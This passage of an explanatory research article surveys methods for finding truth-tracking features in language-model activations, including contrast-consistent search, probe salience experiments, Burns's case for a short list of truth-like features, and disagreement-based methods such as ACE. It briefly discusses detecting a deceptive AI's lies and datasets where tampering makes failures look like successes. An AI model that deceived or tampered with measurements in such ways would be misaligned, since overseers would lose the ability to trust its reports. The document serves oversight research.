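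A low figure can arise in two ways. The prompting method gave political statements scores about as confident as those it gave mathematical ones. Contrast-consistent search gave the two groups different average scores, which suggests that it had partly learned to distinguish the datasets. In both cases, a confident score is poor evidence that the model knows the answer, which weakens Burns's proposal to recognise a model's belief by its confidence.

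Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combined up to 256 simple probes, weighted by their agreement with one another or by their accuracy on the easy labelled statements. The second trained a single probe on both the contrast-consistent loss and the easy labels. Neither remedy worked reliably across the tasks, though ensembles built from principal components were the only unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods that tracked the facts more than the politics when they were meant to.

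The easy labels were most useful for detecting malicious sequences of computer commands. On the 70-billion-parameter model, when at least 99% of the training sequences were harmless, the probe trained on number comparisons ranked a harmless sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time. No other method exceeded 75%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe did so only 67% of the time.

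Malicious commands may have been harder for an unsupervised method to find because they were rare. If a yes/no feature shifts the activations by a fixed distance and is present in a fraction $p$ of the examples, the variance it adds is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 when half of the examples have the feature to about 0.01 when 1% do. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because training only on incorrect maths solutions didn't make the unsupervised probes worse.

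### Measuring which feature wins

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did more damage than the punctuation because it was more salient. But they infer its salience from the damage, so the explanation is circular unless someone measures salience separately.

Experiments from August 2026 come closer to doing so. Researchers trained classifiers on the small model Qwen3-1.7B to tell Spanish texts containing code apart from English prose, so either language or the presence of code was enough to separate the training examples. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the classifiers sorted the texts by language.

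The researchers did the same for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, which ranged from capital letters to lying. For features $i$ and $j$, let $D_{ij}$ be how strongly the classifier favours $i$ on the cases where they conflict, measured in log-odds. They found that

$$D_{ij}\approx s_i-s_j,$$

where each feature has a single strength $s$, much like a chess rating. After estimating the strengths from all the other pairs, they could predict which feature would win in the remaining pair 96.5% of the time for linear probes and 92.4% for full fine-tuning.

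A short calculation suggests where a probe's preference comes from. Suppose Spanish shifts the average activation by a vector $u$ and English by $-u$, while code shifts it by $v$ and prose by $-v$. Spanish code is then at $u+v$ and English prose at $-u-v$, so a simple probe trained to separate them points along $u+v$. Spanish prose is at $u-v$, and its score is

$$(u+v)\cdot(u-v)=\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

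Whenever language shifts the activations further than code does, the score is positive and the probe follows language. This assumes the activations otherwise vary about equally in every direction, but the measured strengths did closely track the size of the shifts.

The calculation is the same whichever feature the researcher wants. If $u$ stands for what people believe and $v$ for truth, a probe trained where the two agree will follow belief whenever belief causes the larger shift, even if every label is correct. In the experiments, lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features. Naming the wanted feature in the prompt usually helped fine-tuned classifiers but barely affected the probes, which fits Canavan and colleagues' result with the political statements.

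The researchers also added one of the two kinds of disagreement case to the training data, labelled according to the weaker feature. The truth table of rules shows that more than one rule still fits this data. In 69% of pairs, the classifier also labelled the other kind correctly. It usually failed when the stronger feature was much stronger, especially if the weaker one was safety-related, such as lying.

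The model may be too small to recognise many of the lies, and the researcher who ran the experiments was about 80% confident that the overall picture is right.

### Burns's case for a short list

Burns accepts that a search might find the wrong feature but is optimistic about finding the right one eventually. The argument concerns a future model that knows more than people do, and rests on four hypotheses:

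1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find all of them.
3. One of them is whether a statement is actually true.
4. Researchers can specify which one without labels, because only a few bits of information are missing.

"Truth-like" here means roughly "consistent under negation", as in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* (Huben, 2022). Burns usually imagines needing one to three more bits to choose between the remaining features, but thinks that even needing ten, enough to choose among 1,024 features, would not change much.

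Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list is short. They expect a model that predicts internet text to benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities. Their experiments don't settle this, because they put Alice's opinions in the prompt, and Burns's hypothesis allows for a prompt to elicit extra features. The political statements are a better test because a competing feature beat factual correctness there without any character in the prompt.

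One commenter on Burns's proposal argued that the list could be astronomically long. Suppose a model stores each of $d$ unrelated facts along its own direction, with the fact's negation at the opposite end. A linear probe can then assign "true" or "false" to each fact independently, so $2^d$ features are perfectly consistent under negation. The commenter thought this unlikely, but expected models to store facts in groups, such as claims that one political party accepts and another rejects. Ten independent groups would give 1,024 truth-like features. Most of these would be odd mixtures that the model never uses, so the argument is stronger against a search that relies on consistency than against Burns's claim about what models represent.

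To find every feature on the list, Burns suggests searching for one, then for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. This can fail if the data are ordinary statements. If truth and belief agree on 95% of the statements and each is "yes" half of the time, their correlation is 0.9. A search that finds belief first will then exclude truth, because the next feature must be uncorrelated with belief. The method needs data on which the two disagree about half of the time. Repeating a search from different random starts may also reveal more than one candidate, since in Farquhar and colleagues' third experiment different starts found both the correct topic and Alice's answer.

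The evidence that truth is on the list comes mostly from questions that people can answer. Probes recovered correct answers from the quirky models even when the models gave wrong ones, but the researchers already knew those answers. Burns argues that a model shown correct answers to questions beyond human ability would continue with more correct answers, and would therefore need to represent whether the earlier ones were true. This is plausible if the model already knows the answers. Burns gave a 75 to 80% probability that future models will represent truth in a usable way, mostly because researchers might be able to adjust the prompt or the training to make them do so.

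Choosing from the list without labels is the least supported step because the confidence test has weaknesses. Burns suggests another way to identify a feature that represents what a deceptive AI would say. Such an AI has to keep track of when it is lying, so its lies should be easier to predict from its own simulated activations than from an honest AI's. Burns sketches this idea only roughly and reports no test of it.

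### Whether truth is simpler

Another commenter argued that the outcome depends mainly on how simply the model represents truth. Reporting the truth has to be simpler than using everything the model knows to produce whatever answer minimises the loss. If the model represents truth along a single direction, reporting it may be much simpler than working out what an evaluator would say. Ordinary training with labels and a preference for simple probes should then find truth as well, so working without labels would not be the method's main advantage. The commenter thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would be simpler, at least for some time after models surpass people.

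*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the opposing worry that an AI may just as naturally learn to predict how a person would answer, especially if its task already requires predicting people. A language model may already compute what a person would say in order to predict text, and a probe could extract that as easily as the truth.

When both features are equally simple to read, a preference for simplicity can't decide between them. Language and the presence of code can each correspond to a single direction, and a probe will still follow the one that shifts the activations further. Preferring simplicity could rule out a reporter that has to run its own elaborate simulation of an evaluator, but it gives much less protection against one that reads a belief the model already represents.

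### Training classifiers to disagree

A researcher can avoid relying on a tie-breaker by training several classifiers that fit the known data in different ways and then checking which one is right. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method of this kind. In its example, two classifiers learn from the same labelled photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. They are also rewarded for making different predictions on unlabelled photographs, which include cows in the desert. One classifier may learn to recognise animals and the other backgrounds. The label on a single photograph of a cow in the desert then shows which classifier to keep.

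The classifiers are separate outputs, or *heads*, of one network. If head $i$ makes the predictions $\hat y_i$, training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal L_{\text{label}}(i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is the error on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how much knowing one head's prediction helps in predicting the other's. The third keeps each head's share of "yes" predictions close to an expected share $p(y)$, so that no head predicts the same thing for every input. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the last two terms.

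Mutual information is a better penalty than simple agreement because it also penalizes heads that always disagree. If two heads each predict "yes" half of the time and always make opposite predictions, each prediction determines the other, so they share one bit, just as they would if they always agreed. Such heads may well be using the same feature. The penalty is zero only when the predictions are independent.

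After training, the method ranks the unlabelled examples by how much the heads disagree about them. The researcher labels the few at the top and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. In tests where a misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, Lee and colleagues did better with 4 labels from the new data than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. The researcher can also look for a pattern in the top-ranked examples before labelling them. If two probes for truth disagree mainly about popular misconceptions, one of them is probably tracking popular belief.

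How well this works for truth and belief depends on the unlabelled statements. Suppose they contain equal numbers of the four kinds in the truth table. Truth and belief then share no information, whereas the rules "true and believed" and "true or believed" share about 0.12 bits. The loss is therefore lower for the two features the researcher hopes to separate. But if truth and belief disagree on only 10% of the statements, they share about 0.53 bits. The heads can then reduce the penalty by disagreeing about statements on which truth and belief agree, which makes at least one head wrong about whether those statements are true.

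### Disagreeing only where it is useful

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) addressed this weakness in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They call the share of unlabelled examples on which the features disagree the *mix rate*. Diversify and Disambiguate works best at a mix rate of 0.5. D-BAT, a similar method that maximises disagreement, works best at 1. ACE needs only a lower bound on the mix rate and encourages the heads to disagree on just that share of the examples.

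With two heads, ACE finds the $k$ unlabelled examples that are most likely to get a "no" from the first head and a "yes" from the second. Call this set $K_{01}$, and the corresponding set with the answers reversed $K_{10}$. The method adds to the ordinary training error

$$\frac1k\sum_{x\in K_{01}}\big[\ell_1(0\mid x)+\ell_2(1\mid x)\big]+\frac1k\sum_{x\in K_{10}}\big[\ell_1(1\mid x)+\ell_2(0\mid x)\big],$$

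where $\ell_1(0\mid x)$ is the first head's loss if the answer to $x$ is "no", and so on. Training makes the heads more confident in the disagreements they already have, then selects the examples again. With 1,000 unlabelled statements and a lower bound of 10%, $k$ would be 50, and the heads would be free to agree on the other 900.

Daniels and colleagues tested these methods on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of land birds and water birds, most of which appear against a matching background. A method's worst group is the combination of bird and background on which it is least accurate.

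| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Bird accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| Diversify and Disambiguate | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE with the higher bound was the only method that learned both features well from bird labels alone. But across six other tests with perfect correlations in training, ACE did poorly when the true mix rate was below the assumed bound. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the bound until the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse, but they used the correct answers to help choose the threshold for "noticeably".

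Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to two of Roger and colleagues' datasets on measurement tampering. On the diamond programs, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method, which ranked real successes above fake ones 98.5% of the time. ACE did this without the untrusted measurements that the best method relies on. On the stories about profit targets, the best method scored 96.1%, well above the 86% that Roger and colleagues reported for it. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in training explain the gap, so the stories dataset may be easier than the original results suggested.

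In these datasets, tampering can make a failure look like a success but never the reverse. The researchers therefore trained the heads to disagree in one direction only, so the head that predicts failure in the disputed cases must be the one for the real outcome. Knowing how the data arose is enough to identify the right head without any labels from those cases. Truth and human belief differ in both directions, because people reject some truths and accept some falsehoods, so the same reasoning can't tell them apart.

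Daniels and colleagues warn that the heads can also disagree because of some unrelated feature while still fitting the labelled data. For example, one probe might track sentence length while the other appears to track truth, and comparing them would not show that the second actually tracks expert opinion. Training more heads could help. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) describes the general form of these methods for any number of classifiers, which a researcher can train together or one at a time.

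### How many labels it takes

With $m$ yes/no labels there are $2^m$ possible sets of answers, and each set can single out at most one candidate. Choosing among $k$ candidates therefore takes at least

$$m\ge\log_2 k$$

labels in the worst case. Two candidates need one label, the four rules in the truth table need two, and Burns's 1,024 features would need ten.

The researcher can reach the minimum number of labels only by repeatedly finding statements that split the remaining candidates in half. Suppose there are eight candidates, and in every available disagreement case one candidate differs from the other seven. Each label might eliminate just one candidate, so the researcher could need seven labels instead of three.

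The formula also shows why a short list matters. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem leaves $2^N$ rules tied on $N$ questions, and $\log_2 2^N=N$. If a probe could compute all of them, the researcher would have to label every question, and the unsupervised search would have saved no work.

The unlabelled examples must also include disagreement cases. If these make up 1% of the pool, labelling 128 randomly chosen examples has a 28% chance of missing all of them. Classifiers trained to disagree can identify them directly.

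Finally, the labels have to be right where truth and belief differ. Suppose truth and popular belief are the two remaining candidates, and each label on a disputed statement has an independent 80% chance of being correct. A majority vote of five labels then favors truth 94% of the time. If the labellers instead share the popular belief on 80% of the disputed statements, the vote favors belief 94% of the time, and adding more labels from the same people makes that mistake more likely.
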